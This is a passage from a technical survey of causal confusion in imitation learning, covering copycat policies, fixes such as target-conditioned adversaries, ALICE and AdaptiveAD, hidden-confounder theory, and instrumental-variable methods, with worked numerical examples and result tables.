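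This simple form of the method removes too much information. The previous action and the next one are usually similar, so an encoder that removes everything about the previous action must also remove much of what the decoder needs. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the correct next action as an additional input, and call the result a target-conditioned adversary. The encoder now maximises H(Aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, Aₜ), the uncertainty about the previous action that remains when both eₜ and the next action are known. Removing information that the next action already reveals does not increase this uncertainty, so the encoder is no longer trained to remove it.

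In the earlier brake-lamp example, the expert brakes on half of all steps and repeats the last action 95 percent of the time. The previous action carries one bit of information. Knowing the next action provides about 0.71 bits of that, which leaves 0.29 bits for the encoder to remove. If eₜ contained only the correct next action, the adversary would still lack the full 0.29 bits, which is the best result the encoder can achieve. If eₜ contained the previous action, the adversary would lack nothing, and the encoder would incur the largest penalty. The encoder is therefore penalized for copying but incurs no extra penalty for predicting the next action correctly.

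Wen and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which makes it costly for eₜ to carry information of any kind. The encoder outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and the decoder receives a random sample from it. Training penalises the distance between this distribution and a standard normal distribution, which would be the same for every observation and therefore tell the decoder nothing. The encoder has to keep whatever reduces the imitation error enough to justify the penalty. The complete training objective, which the encoder and decoder minimise, is

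imitation error + λ × (bottleneck penalty) − α × (adversary's error),

where λ and α set the weight of each part. The average rewards on four of the six robots were as follows. The row for DAgger gives its result with 1,000 expert queries.

| Policy | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one observation | 1300 | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Cloning, two observations | 1750 | 293 | 592 | 820 |
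| Two observations, with adversary and bottleneck | 2150 | 1086 | 1296 | 1250 |
| DAgger | 2240 | 1120 | 2170 | 1270 |
| Expert | 2348 | 1780 | 2428 | 1336 |

The method also improved on ordinary cloning for the other two robots, although its reward on Humanoid was only 671, compared with the expert's 4963. On all six robots, its actions were harder to predict from past actions than the ordinary clone's. This and the higher rewards support the view that copying caused some of the original failure. However, some of the gain comes from the bottleneck, which does not specifically target the previous action. On Hopper, the reward was 473 with the bottleneck alone, 683 with the target-conditioned adversary alone, and 1086 with both. Combining the bottleneck with an adversary that was not conditioned on the target gave only 322 on Hopper but matched the full method on Walker2D, so the benefit of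 conditioning on the target depends on the task.

A separate test on Hopper checked whether eₜ still helped predict the previous action once the next action was known. A new network given the next action and the ordinary clone's eₜ predicted the previous action with an error of 0.38 thousandths. With the eₜ from the target-conditioned adversary, the error was 5.97 thousandths, about the same as the 5.00 thousandths it reached from the next action alone.

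Adding the adversary makes the policy worse at predicting the next action. On held-out Hopper demonstrations, the error was 0.89 thousandths for ordinary cloning, 9.48 with the target-conditioned adversary and 14.62 with the unconditioned one. Anyone choosing between these policies by validation error would pick ordinary cloning, which earned the lowest reward. Some of the lost accuracy was probably useful, though, since even the full method remained well below the expert. Wen and colleagues also report that their gains on image-based tasks were not yet significant, so the robot results are limited evidence that the method would help cars that rely on cameras.

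*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) keeps the full history as input but reweights the training examples. It first fits a simple copycat model that predicts the expert's next action from past actions alone. The model's squared error on each example is called the "action prediction error", and examples with larger errors get larger weights in the cloning loss. At the traffic light, the copycat model is wrong only on the frame where the expert presses the throttle. If that frame had a weight of 599 and each of the other 599 frames had a weight of 1, a policy that copied past actions would be wrong on half the total weight, so training would strongly favour using the light.

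This keeps the full history available, but it makes training depend heavily on a few frames. The copycat predictor also errs when a demonstrator carelessly jerks the wheel, so the method may give extra weight to such mistakes. It works best when the policy can observe what causes most changes in action.

In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) argue that adversarial training and reweighting have struggled with images. Their policy has a separate memory module that receives the observation history and learns to predict the *change* in the expert's action, Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁. While an expert drives steadily, the change is close to zero whatever the action is, so training does little to make the module record the action itself. When a pedestrian steps into the road and the expert brakes, the change is large, and the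 module has to identify what in the history accounts for it.

The part of the network that chooses the action receives the latest image directly, along with the features that the memory module extracts from the history. Training does not use errors in the chosen action to adjust the memory module, because the network could then reduce those errors by storing the previous action in the memory, and the shortcut would return. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective does not guarantee the removal of all information about the previous action. They report better performance than earlier fixes in CARLA and on three simulated robots with image inputs. The design may be a drawback when keeping an action steady depends on history, as in holding a particular speed, because the memory module learns only what helps to predict changes. In the CARLA tests, no method received the car's speed.

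### Separate branches for the scene and the car's own motion

Planners like VAD have a related problem because they need the car's speed but can rely on it too much. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) attribute this to VAD combining the car's motion with the camera features early on, before it plans, which lets the planner rely on the motion without using much of the scene. Their system, AdaptiveAD, has two branches that each propose a plan. One plans from a picture of the scene built without the car's own motion, while the other uses the motion. A further module combines the two proposals, starting from a summary of the scene.

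On nuScenes, AdaptiveAD reduced VAD's average error from 0.61 to 0.47 metres and its collision rate from 0.28 to 0.12 percent. These VAD figures differ from those of Li and colleagues because they come from Tang and colleagues' reimplementation. Open-loop scores are weak evidence about a shortcut they reward, so the tests on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark that runs in CARLA, are more useful. In these tests, Tang and colleagues multiplied the speed input by a constant and let each system drive. The driving score runs from 0 to 100, and the success rate is the share of routes completed successfully.

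| Speed input | VAD: driving score | AdaptiveAD: driving score | VAD: success | AdaptiveAD: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 44.35 | 49.47 | 16.91% | 19.23% |
| Half the true speed | 41.22 | 45.81 | 13.18% | 16.44% |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 22.78 | 29.88 | 7.27% | 9.54% |
| Zero | 14.63 | 19.91 | 3.45% | 5.82% |

With the speed input set to zero, VAD kept 33 percent of its normal driving score and AdaptiveAD kept 40 percent. With the input halved, both kept about 93 percent. Separate branches therefore made the planner only slightly less sensitive to a false speed, and the second branch still uses the speed by design. The test also did not measure how often either car failed to brake or restart when its speed reading was correct.

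With the branches separated, the scene branch cannot correct for the car's movement between frames, so moving objects blur in its picture of the road. When Tang and colleagues added the two branches without their other changes, the average error on nuScenes rose from 0.57 to 0.62 metres, although collisions fell from 0.22 to 0.15 percent. They recovered most of the lost accuracy by training the scene branch to reproduce the motion branch's sharper picture. This could let some information about the car's motion back into the scene branch, but they argue that the amount is negligible because the training concentrates on other road users. The complete system processes 3.0 frames a second, against 3.4 for the single-branch version. Even with the correct speed, it completed fewer than one in five of the closed-loop routes.

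## Whether the failure is causal or ordinary distribution shift

Researchers who try to stop cloned policies from copying past actions usually treat the copying as a mistake about causes. Spencer and colleagues argued in 2021 that the problem is instead ordinary covariate shift, which is especially severe here because the policy's actions affect its later inputs. If the problem is causal, engineers should work out which inputs the policy may use. If it is covariate shift, they should collect more data, use a more flexible policy, or correct for the situations that the policy's own actions lead to.

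### The objection

The argument against de Haan and colleagues has five steps.

1. The supposed confounder is Zₜ, the previous observation and action. Neither is hidden, because the recordings contain both.
2. An input X and an action A are unconfounded if P(A | do(X)) equals P(A | X). Spencer and colleagues found no variable in the 2019 experiments that would make the two differ.
3. Suppose that the learner observes every relevant variable, that the data are unlimited, and that the recordings have full support, meaning that every combination of inputs turns up in them sooner or later. Cloning then learns P(A | X) exactly and recovers the expert.
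4. If cloning fails when nothing is hidden, either there were too few data or the policy class was misspecified, so that no policy in it matches the expert.
5. Some prediction error then remains. It does the most damage when the policy relies on inputs that predict the expert well but depend on the policy's own last action.

The causal graph from 2019 supports the second step because Zₜ affects the expert's action only through the variables in X. The brake lamp alone is confounded with braking, but it gives no further information about braking to a learner that also knows whether a pedestrian is there. This holds whether the driver's pedal or an engineer's switch turned the lamp on. A theorem in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) supports the third step. If the learner's inputs include every direct cause of the expert's action, and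 no hidden variable influences both that action and something else, then a learner that matches the expert's action probabilities also matches the expert's reward.

### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues then ask how much worse than the expert a cloned policy can perform when data are unlimited. The answer depends on whether the policy class contains the expert's policy, and on a number C. To find C, divide how often the learner visits each situation by how often the expert does, and take the largest ratio. C is infinite if the learner reaches a situation that the expert never visits. As in DAgger's bound, T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost.

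| Regime | Most that cloning can add to the expert's cost | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: the policy class contains the expert's policy | Nothing, once ε reaches zero | More demonstrations and a flexible enough policy |
| "Goldilocks": it does not, but the expert visits every situation that the learner reaches | TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller | Reweighting the demonstrations with the help of a simulator |
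| Hard: it does not, and the learner reaches situations that the expert never visits | T²ε | New labels from the expert, as in DAgger |

With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, a clone that visits no situation more than C = 5 times as often as the expert loses at most 0.5. If C is 1,000, the first formula gives 100, so the lower T²ε bound of 10 applies. Spencer and colleagues speculate that the middle regime is common in real applications, but they report no measurements of C.

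In the last two regimes, no remedy helps if mistakes are irreversible, because even DAgger's bound is then T²ε.

### What ALICE does

For the middle regime, Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE, short for Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts. It requires stored demonstrations and a simulator, but no further help from the expert. The current policy runs in the simulator to sample the situations it gets into. The algorithm estimates how much more often the policy visits each situation than the expert did, and weights the stored demonstrations by that ratio. If the policy visits a situation ten times as often as the expert did, a demonstration from that situation counts ten times. Training on the weighted data produces a new policy, which visits different situations, so the procedure repeats.

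The extra cost is then at most Tu(ε + γ), where γ is the error in the estimated ratios. In the example above, this is 0.1 if the estimates are perfect. However, ε here is the error on the *weighted* demonstrations, which can be higher than cloning's if the policy often gets into situations that are hard to imitate. Large ratios are also difficult to estimate, so in practice Spencer and colleagues make the weights more equal.

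Another version of ALICE compares outcomes instead of actions. It trains the policy to reach situations on the next step that resemble those the expert reached, and uses a second network to detect any remaining difference. This works without a finite C, but the policy must be able to return to the expert's usual situations in a single step, which Spencer and colleagues admit is often a very strong requirement.

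The ALICE paper reports no test in which ALICE beats behaviour cloning, because plain cloning left almost no room for improvement on the standard benchmarks. The experiments used 25 expert trajectories per task and compared clones trained with and without the previous action as an input. The table gives average rewards and their spread.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | Cloning with the previous action |
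|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | −105.4 ± 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 4515 ± 111 | 4388 ± 495 | 4338 ± 792 |
| Walker2d | 5496 ± 89 | 5349 ± 634 | 4451 ± 1491 |
| Ant | 4186 ± 1081 | 3353 ± 1801 | 2919 ± 1968 |

The MountainCar result is the most relevant to the dispute, because de Haan and colleagues reported in 2019 that including the previous action does harm on that task. Spencer and colleagues say the harm disappeared with stronger optimisation and different networks, as their argument predicts. But they give no results with the previous action for Hopper or the Atari games, where de Haan and colleagues also found harm. Later groups found it again on many Atari games. On Walker2d and Ant, the clone's average performance did fall when it was given the previous action, though the spread is too wide to conclude much.

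These tasks are also fully observed, so they don't show what happens when the policy needs a history of observations. For that case, Spencer and colleagues cite *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They say that in that paper, cloning with a better network and no adversary often earns about as much reward as DAgger. On Hopper, however, the information bottleneck alone earned less than half of DAgger's reward.

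### Testing the objection on the brake lamp

The earlier calculation with the pedestrian and the brake lamp shows where the objection holds. Suppose first that the detector never errs, so following it is always right. Copying the lamp is wrong on the 5 percent of steps where the situation has just changed. All four combinations of lamp and detector occur in the recordings, so cloning learns to follow the detector given enough data, and any failure comes from having too little. For example, a recording with 20 transitions has a 36 percent chance of containing no change, in which case the lamp and the detector agree throughout.

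If the detector errs on 10 percent of steps, unlimited data do not help. When the lamp is dark and the detector registers a pedestrian, the expert brakes with probability 0.32 in the recordings, as calculated earlier, but with probability 0.9 if an engineer has switched the lamp off. P(A | X) and P(A | do(X)) therefore differ, and the second step of the objection fails. The learner has only a noisy reading of the pedestrian, so the pedestrian's presence a moment ago, which influenced both the lamp and the braking now, acts as a hidden confounder.

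Spencer and colleagues agree that hidden confounders make cloning fail even with unlimited data. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a perfect clone earns half of the expert's reward because of a hidden confounder. Spencer and colleagues also list partial observability among the reasons a learner may be unable to match its expert, so they could equally call the noisy detector a case of misspecification.

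Covariate shift is a less accurate name for the failure, because it means that the inputs change in frequency while the right response to each input stays the same. That holds with the perfect detector but not with the noisy one. When the lamp is dark and the noisy detector registers a pedestrian, the probability that braking is right rises from 0.32 in the recordings to 0.9 once the never-braking policy is driving.

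This difference affects whether ALICE would work. If ALICE computes its weights from the lamp and the detector alone, every demonstration with the same pair of readings gets the same weight, and the probability of braking stays at 0.32. If the simulator and the demonstrations also record where the pedestrian really was, the weights can differ. Cases with a pedestrian in front of the car and a dark lamp make up 2.5 percent of the recordings but half of the never-braking policy's steps, so those demonstrations get a weight of 20. Those with an empty road and a dark lamp get a weight of about 1.05. The weighted probability of braking is then 0.9, and the retrained policy brakes.

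*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* states the comparison behind this example in general terms. Cloning favours copying past actions when the expert changes action less often than the highest-reward policy mispredicts the expert's action in the recordings. This can happen with any amount of data. Its authors call the argument not fully rigorous, since some other policy might both predict better than copying and earn a high reward. They attribute the highest-reward policy's error to noisy demonstrations, difficult optimisation or a mismatched policy class, so their account of the copycat problem is largely compatible with the objection.

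### What the causal description adds

Even when no variables are hidden, the objection depends on full support, which real recordings rarely have. P(A | X) and P(A | do(X)) may agree in the states the expert visited, but the clone must also act in other states. For example, a careful driver never approaches a pedestrian at full speed with the brakes off, so recordings of that driver, however many there are, don't determine what a clone will do in that situation.

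In an appendix to the 2019 paper, de Haan and colleagues give a reason to expect such gaps: in many tasks, the past completely determines part of the current observation. For example, the car's frame is always in the picture, and a robot's goal stays fixed throughout an episode. When an expert acts consistently in such a predictable world, many combinations of inputs never occur.

Two policies can then fit the recordings equally well, and ε does not distinguish between them. A causal graph does, because it shows which relationships will still hold when the policy takes over. An engineer who has the graph can remove the lamp from the policy's inputs before the car drives, whereas ALICE has to run the policy in a simulator first.

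But the graph is only useful if somebody knows it, and de Haan and colleagues' procedure for finding it requires querying an expert or trying out policies. The procedure therefore still needs the interaction that the objection emphasises.

### Later contributions

Choudhury and Bagnell, who both worked on the objection, later studied the hidden-variable case with Swamy and colleagues. Their paper, *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), gave the dispute a more causal form. One of its tasks has five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner does not know, and has to work it out from unreliable feedback after each pull.

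Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90 percent of the time and the feedback is false 30 percent of the time. The learner pulls a lever at random and gets negative feedback. The probability that this lever is correct should fall from 20 percent to about 10 percent. A clone, however, treats its own pull as if the expert had made it, and the expert seldom pulls a wrong lever, so its estimate rises to 79 percent. The clone will probably pull the same lever again, and a second negative result raises the estimate to 98 percent.

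In the simulations, clones that failed in this way kept pulling their first lever for 2,000 steps and did no better than chance. Learners that trained on their own behaviour matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. When the expert made more mistakes, the recordings were more like the learner's own behaviour, so clones succeeded over a wider range of feedback error rates. This agrees with the role of C in the 2021 bounds.

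Swamy and colleagues correct the error by treating the learner's past actions as interventions, written do(a), which give no information about the hidden fact. They therefore use causal reasoning where a variable is hidden, but still classify the 2019 experiments as covariate shift. They also argue that a learner must interact with its environment to be sure of avoiding the copycat problem, and doubt that repairs based on recordings alone will transfer to real tasks. Their lower bound shows that such repairs fail on *some* tasks, which is compatible with the gains several of them have achieved in simulation.

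*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that gaps in the data matter more than the training objective. A simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit password, and its policy needed past camera frames to know how far it had got. The researchers trained the policy's image encoder to predict the number of buttons pressed so far. Predictions improved on new expert recordings, but on the policy's own attempts their accuracy fell from 86 to 18 percent, and task success fell from 56 to 19 percent. The encoder had apparently learned to infer the count from cues that were reliable only when the expert was acting.

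Sobol Mark and colleagues' remedy was, in a sense, to choose the inputs by hand. A person describes which events matter, such as a button press, and a vision-language model picks out the frames where they happen. On four real robot tasks, policies that received only these frames and the current one succeeded 53.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.8 percent for policies given regularly spaced past frames. On a mug-swapping task, the policy given regularly spaced frames eventually caught up as demonstrations were added, as we would expect if the failure came from limited data. They report the effect of adding demonstrations for that task only.

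Choosing the right inputs, however, does not prevent compounding error. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) accept that ordinary imitation can recover the expert when nothing is hidden and there are enough demonstrations. They simulated robots in mazes where a hidden wind disturbed a compass, and the wind changed between training and testing. Policies that used every available input almost never reached the goal. Cloning without the compass achieved 88.9 percent of the expert's success rate in a medium maze (about 300 steps) and 71.2 percent in a large one (about 700 steps). With a humanoid robot and more than 1,000 steps, it achieved 30.8 percent, although the more complex body may account for part of that drop. The clone in the large maze followed the expert's path at first, then drifted off it and could not recover. With the same choice of inputs and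 added practice in the simulator, policies averaged about 90 percent of the expert's success rate.

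## When the demonstrator sees what the learner cannot

Researchers disagree about whether anything was confounded in the 2019 experiments, but both sides accept that a truly hidden confounder makes cloning fail however much data there is. A demonstrator's private information can be such a confounder. For example, a driver may hear a horn that the cameras do not record, and the horn affects both what the driver does and how well it turns out. The recordings then contain a link between action and outcome that exists only because the driver heard the horn, and more recordings of the same driver do not remove it.

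### A prize, a frog and two boxes

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, reduce the problem to two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

Let Θ be the number of the box with the prize, and A the number of the box opened. In the recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. A model that fits the recordings perfectly therefore has P(A = 1) = 1/2 and P(prize | A = 1) = 1, and both are correct predictions about the expert.

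Now the model has to play. It draws its action from P(A) and happens to open box 1. If it conditions on this choice as it would on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

The model now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, and would have done the same if it had chosen box 2, but it finds the prize only half of the time. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

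The 1 and the 0 in the formula are the probabilities that the *expert* opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 or box 2. The model chose without knowing Θ, so its choice is equally likely in both cases and carries no information. Treating the choice as an intervention removes those two factors:

P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 1/2, so P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, but not from having opened it.

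This calculation depends on the causal graph. In a different game, where a host waits for the player to choose and then puts the prize in the chosen box, P(prize | do(A = 1)) would be 1. Recordings of the two games would look identical, so collecting more of them would not reveal which game the model is about to play. If the recordings included Θ, and the model could see it too, conditioning and intervening would give the same answer and cloning would work.

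### Sequence models that read their own outputs

In a longer task, the learner's mistaken inference from one action affects its next action. Ortega and colleagues simulated a five-lever task like the one in the previous section. The expert pulls the best lever 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The best lever pays out 75 percent of the time and each of the others 25 percent. As before, a learner that conditions on its own pulls can become more confident in a lever that has just failed to pay out.

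Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. With conditioning, the learner settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs. In one of those, it pulled that lever in 19 rounds and collected five payouts. With interventions, the learner pulled the best lever in at least four of the last five rounds of every run. Six runs are only an illustration, but they fit the expected pattern.

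Language models can make the same error because they generate each word from all the text so far, including their own earlier words. The people who wrote the training text often knew things that it does not state. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says "cheeseburgers" when a customer asks what is on the menu. It accepts the customer's correction that the menu is tacos, then says "cheeseburgers" again when the customer repeats the question.

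Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the two dishes are equally likely, and the assistant learned from transcripts of staff who name the right dish 99 percent of the time. A customer is nine times as likely to object "it's tacos" when tacos are on the menu as when cheeseburgers are. The assistant picks cheeseburgers at random, and the customer objects. If the assistant treats its own answer as a staff member's, the odds on cheeseburgers are 99 to 1 before the objection and 11 to 1 after it, or 92 percent. If it treats the answer as an intervention, the odds start even and drop to 1 to 9, or 10 percent.

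This matters less when the user's words make the hidden facts clear, because the two calculations then give nearly the same result. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many domains. It is larger when the prompt is ambiguous and the model cannot get more information. It could also persist across generations of models, since training a new model on an earlier one's text would confirm the earlier one's errors.

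The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose, "counterfactual teaching", needs an expert who knows the hidden facts during training. The learner predicts the expert's action and then takes its own. The expert states what they would have done, and the training loss depends on the probability the learner had given to the expert's action. The procedure resembles DAgger but has a different purpose. DAgger prepares a policy for unfamiliar situations, and its advantage over cloning disappears if the policy can predict the expert exactly. Counterfactual teaching is meant to correct the bias from a hidden variable, which remains even when prediction is exact.

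A learner that has only recordings cannot consult the expert, and switching to another recording does not help. If the learner opens box 1 in the prize game, the only recordings it can switch to are those in which the expert opened box 1 knowing that the prize was there. Ortega and colleagues describe learning such behaviour from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden variable.

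### When imitation can still succeed

Some private information does no harm. Zhang and colleagues define when a learner can manage without it. Let X be the action and Y the outcome, usually a reward that the learner never observes. Given a causal graph and a list of the learner's inputs, the expert's outcome is *imitable* if the recordings determine a policy π on those inputs for which

P(Y | do(π)) = P(Y)

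in every model that fits the graph. The left side is the distribution of outcomes when the learner acts, and the right side is the expert's. The policy has to work in every such model because the recordings may not show which one is true.

By the theorem on direct causes from the previous section, one sufficient condition is that the learner observes every variable with an arrow into X and that no hidden variable confounds X.

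The π-backdoor criterion is more general. Deleting every arrow that leaves X leaves only the connections between X and Y that come from other causes. The criterion is met if some set Z of the learner's inputs makes X and Y independent in this reduced graph, and the policy P(X | Z) then imitates the expert. If no such set exists, the outcome is not, in general, imitable from the graph and the recordings, although Zhang and colleagues show that particular features of the recorded probabilities sometimes make imitation possible.

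Their main example is a drone that films a motorway. It records the cars' speeds and positions but misses the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver sees. In a simplified version with two positions and a light that is on or off, the right action is to accelerate when position and light match. For either position, they match with probability one half, so a policy given only the position is right half of the time, while the driver is always right.

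*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) adds the example of a driver who reacts to a car horn. The learner has no microphone, but its cameras show the cars whose positions determine whether the horn sounds. The table applies both results to these graphs. In each graph, the action also affects the outcome.

| Direct causes of the action | Other causes of the outcome | Learner's inputs | All direct causes observed? | π-backdoor set |
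|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Positions | Positions | Yes | Positions |
| Positions, tail light | Positions, tail light | Positions | No | None |
| Positions, tail light | Positions | Positions | No | Positions |
| Horn | Cars in front, behind and beside | All three | No | All three |
| Horn | Cars in front, behind and beside | In front and behind | No | None |

In the third row, the driver reacts to a light that doesn't affect the outcome. The learner cannot predict each action, but it can imitate the driver well enough by taking each action as often as the driver does in the same position. In the fourth row, the cameras show everything the driver could have learned from the horn about the outcome. Without the side camera, a learner in the paper's numerical example does no better than chance.

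The problem is harder when the expert takes several actions in a row, because an early action can carry hidden information that a later one relies on. Kumor and colleagues construct an example with two hidden coins, each showing 0 or 1. The expert's first action copies the first coin. A signal then shows 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, and the expert's second action copies the signal. The outcome is good if the two actions differ when the second coin shows 1 and match when it shows 0. The expert always succeeds, because the first coin's effects on the two actions cancel out. A learner sees the signal but neither coin, so its first action can match the first coin only by luck, and it succeeds half the time whatever it does.

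This case passes an older criterion for sequences of actions, because that criterion cuts the arrows into later actions before it checks earlier ones. The sequential π-backdoor criterion starts with the last action. It finds suitable inputs for that action, redraws the graph with the learner's choice in place of the expert's, and then checks the action before it. In the coin example, the second action has to use the signal, so the redrawn graph contains a path from the first action back to the first coin, then through the signal and the second action to the outcome. The check fails because the learner has no input before the first action that could block this path.

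The sequential version also allows some mistakes. The learner can fail to imitate the first action without harm if the outcome depends only on the last action and the learner can base that last action on an input the first action did not affect.

### When the hidden context changes

Giving the learner an additional input can also turn a hidden variable into a source of error. In the windy mazes of Tagor and colleagues, described in the previous section, only the expert can observe the robot's true orientation. The compass affects nothing, but its reading depends on both orientation and wind, so orientation and wind are correlated among moments with the same reading. Because the expert's turns depend on orientation and the robot's success depends on wind, a learner that uses the compass learns a correlation between turning and success that holds only for the winds in the recordings.

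Tagor and colleagues tracked three imitation methods during training, each with and without the compass, with the wind unchanged from the demonstrations. The two versions earned similar rewards, and the compass sometimes helped. The versions with the compass failed only after the wind changed. Closed-loop evaluation, which reveals the brake-lamp failure at once, could not have revealed this one under the original wind.

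The results for a humanoid robot were less clear. In the largest maze, the expert succeeded only 7 percent of the time. Cloning scored 8 percent without the disturbed sensor and 5 percent with it, a difference within the margin of error.

Applying the sequential criterion to a thousand steps or more is impractical, so Tagor and colleagues apply it to a short window and reuse the result at every step. They prove that this is valid if hidden influences reach back no further than the window and the causal structure stays the same over time. In the large maze, windows of one to ten steps worked best. The learner still lacks the orientation, so the condition for exact imitation fails in these mazes. The graph shows which input to drop, but the good results without it are experimental and not guaranteed by the theorem.

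### The pilot in the wind

Sometimes the demonstrator does not know the hidden variable either. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot who tries to fly a quadcopter straight in a persistent wind. A gust pushes the craft to the left and is still blowing a moment later. In the recording, the craft is left of its line and still heading left, although the pilot is steering back. A clone trained on this recording can learn to turn left when it is already left of its line.

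In their model, the recorded action is

aₜ = π(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁,

where sₜ is the position, π(sₜ) is what the pilot intended, and each disturbance u affects two successive actions. The disturbance uₜ₋₁ is therefore part of the current action and, through the previous action, also part of the current position.

A small example shows how large the bias can be. Let sₜ be the distance from the line, let each action add to that distance, and suppose the pilot tries to correct half of it at every step, so that π(s) = −0.5s. The disturbances are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then sₜ has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with uₜ₋₁. A linear regression of the recorded actions on sₜ has a slope of −0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25, so the clone corrects only a quarter of the distance at each step. In the same wind, the standard deviation of the clone's distance from the line is 2.8, compared with 2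 for the pilot. More recordings would not remove the bias, because they would only make the estimate of −0.25 more precise.

Instrumental variables, a technique from econometrics, can remove this bias. An instrument is a variable that influences the learner's input, is independent of the hidden disturbance, and affects the action only through that input. Swamy and colleagues use the previous position, sₜ₋₁, which influences sₜ but was fixed before the disturbance uₜ₋₁ occurred.

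The estimate takes two regressions. The first predicts the current position from the previous one, which in the example gives 0.75sₜ₋₁. The second fits the recorded action to this *predicted* position. The prediction does not depend on uₜ₋₁, so the disturbance averages out. The covariance between action and prediction is −1.125 and the variance of the prediction is 2.25, so the slope is −1.125 / 2.25 = −0.5, as the pilot intended.

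Swamy and colleagues offer two algorithms for nonlinear policies. One of them, DoubIL, requires a simulator. It clones the recordings in the usual way, runs the resulting policy for one simulated step from each recorded position, and pairs the simulated position with the action the pilot actually took next. The simulated position contains a new disturbance in place of the one in the recorded action, so cloning these pairs avoids the original bias.

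But the simulated randomness can introduce a different bias. In the example, DoubIL recovers the slope of −0.5 if it simulates the first policy's average action, but gets only −0.28 if it draws random actions and fits each simulated position separately, because scatter in an input flattens a fitted line. The general form of the method avoids this by averaging the policy's output over several simulated positions before comparing it with the recorded action.

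ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains the policy π against a second network f, which receives only the previous state s. With s′ and a′ for the state and action that followed, f tries to increase the average of

2(a′ − π(s′)) f(s) − f(s)²,

while π tries to reduce it. The best choice for f(s) is the policy's average error after state s, and the expression then equals the average of that error squared. It reaches zero when the previous state no longer helps to predict the policy's errors.

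Swamy and colleagues added such noise to three simulated tasks. On two running robots, both algorithms clearly beat cloning and nearly matched the expert once they had enough demonstrations. Comparing a clone with an instrument-based policy also gives a rough check for hidden noise. If the two still differ after training on plenty of data, the recordings probably contain correlated noise, and the difference is largest in the states where the noise has the most influence.

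The method assumes that the noise is added to the action. Without this assumption, the recordings give only upper and lower limits on the pilot's policy. The engineers must also know how long a disturbance lasts, because the instrument has to be a state from before the disturbance began. An earlier state predicts the current state less well, so it is a weaker instrument and gives a looser guarantee.

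### Finding an instrument, and combining two kinds of hidden variable

Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, found that DoubIL and ResiduIL both performed much worse when each disturbance affected three actions instead of the assumed two.

They propose a test that uses the recordings to choose the instrument. It fits a policy with a candidate past state as the instrument and subtracts that policy's output from the recorded actions. The remainder is noise independent of the candidate if the candidate is valid, and usually still depends on the candidate if it is not. In three simulated tasks, the test picked the right state more than 80 percent of the time given enough demonstrations.

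Zeng and colleagues also prove that the test cannot work when every relationship is linear and all the noise is normally distributed, because invalid candidates then pass too. The quadcopter example above would be such a case if its gusts were normally distributed.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) combines the expert's private information and noise that nobody sees in a single model. Its example is airline pricing. The staff who set profit margins know about holidays and events that are missing from the data, while fluctuating operating costs, which the staff do not know at the time, also change the final price. A policy therefore needs the history to infer the season, but the costs contaminate the recent history.

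The DML-IL algorithm uses the history up to k steps ago as the instrument, where k is the number of steps the noise lasts. A model learns to generate the last k steps from that older history, and the policy then trains on the generated steps instead of the recorded ones.

With 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, cloning with or without the history earned about as little as random pricing. ResiduIL, which deals only with the noise, did better, and DML-IL did best. DML-IL's advantage over ResiduIL had almost disappeared at k = 20, because a history that ends 20 steps ago contains little information about current demand. In Shao and colleagues' bound on the gap between learner and expert, more demonstrations do not reduce the term for what the history leaves unknown about the expert's private information.

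The prize-or-frog problem also applies to DML-IL. When the learned policy runs, the history contains the policy's own actions, but the method treats them as the expert's. This is safe only if the observations alone reveal enough about the hidden context.

### How often a graph or an instrument is available

None of these papers reports how many real tasks have a known causal graph or a valid instrument. In their simulated tests, the researchers built the hidden variables into the environment, so they knew the graph and how long the noise lasted.

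An engineer may know enough about a small system to draw a usable graph. For example, knowing that wind disturbs a compass is enough to justify removing the compass. The graphical criteria are no help in discovering such facts, and they apply to named variables, not raw pixels. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that their approach requires knowing the causal diagram and leave camera images to future work.

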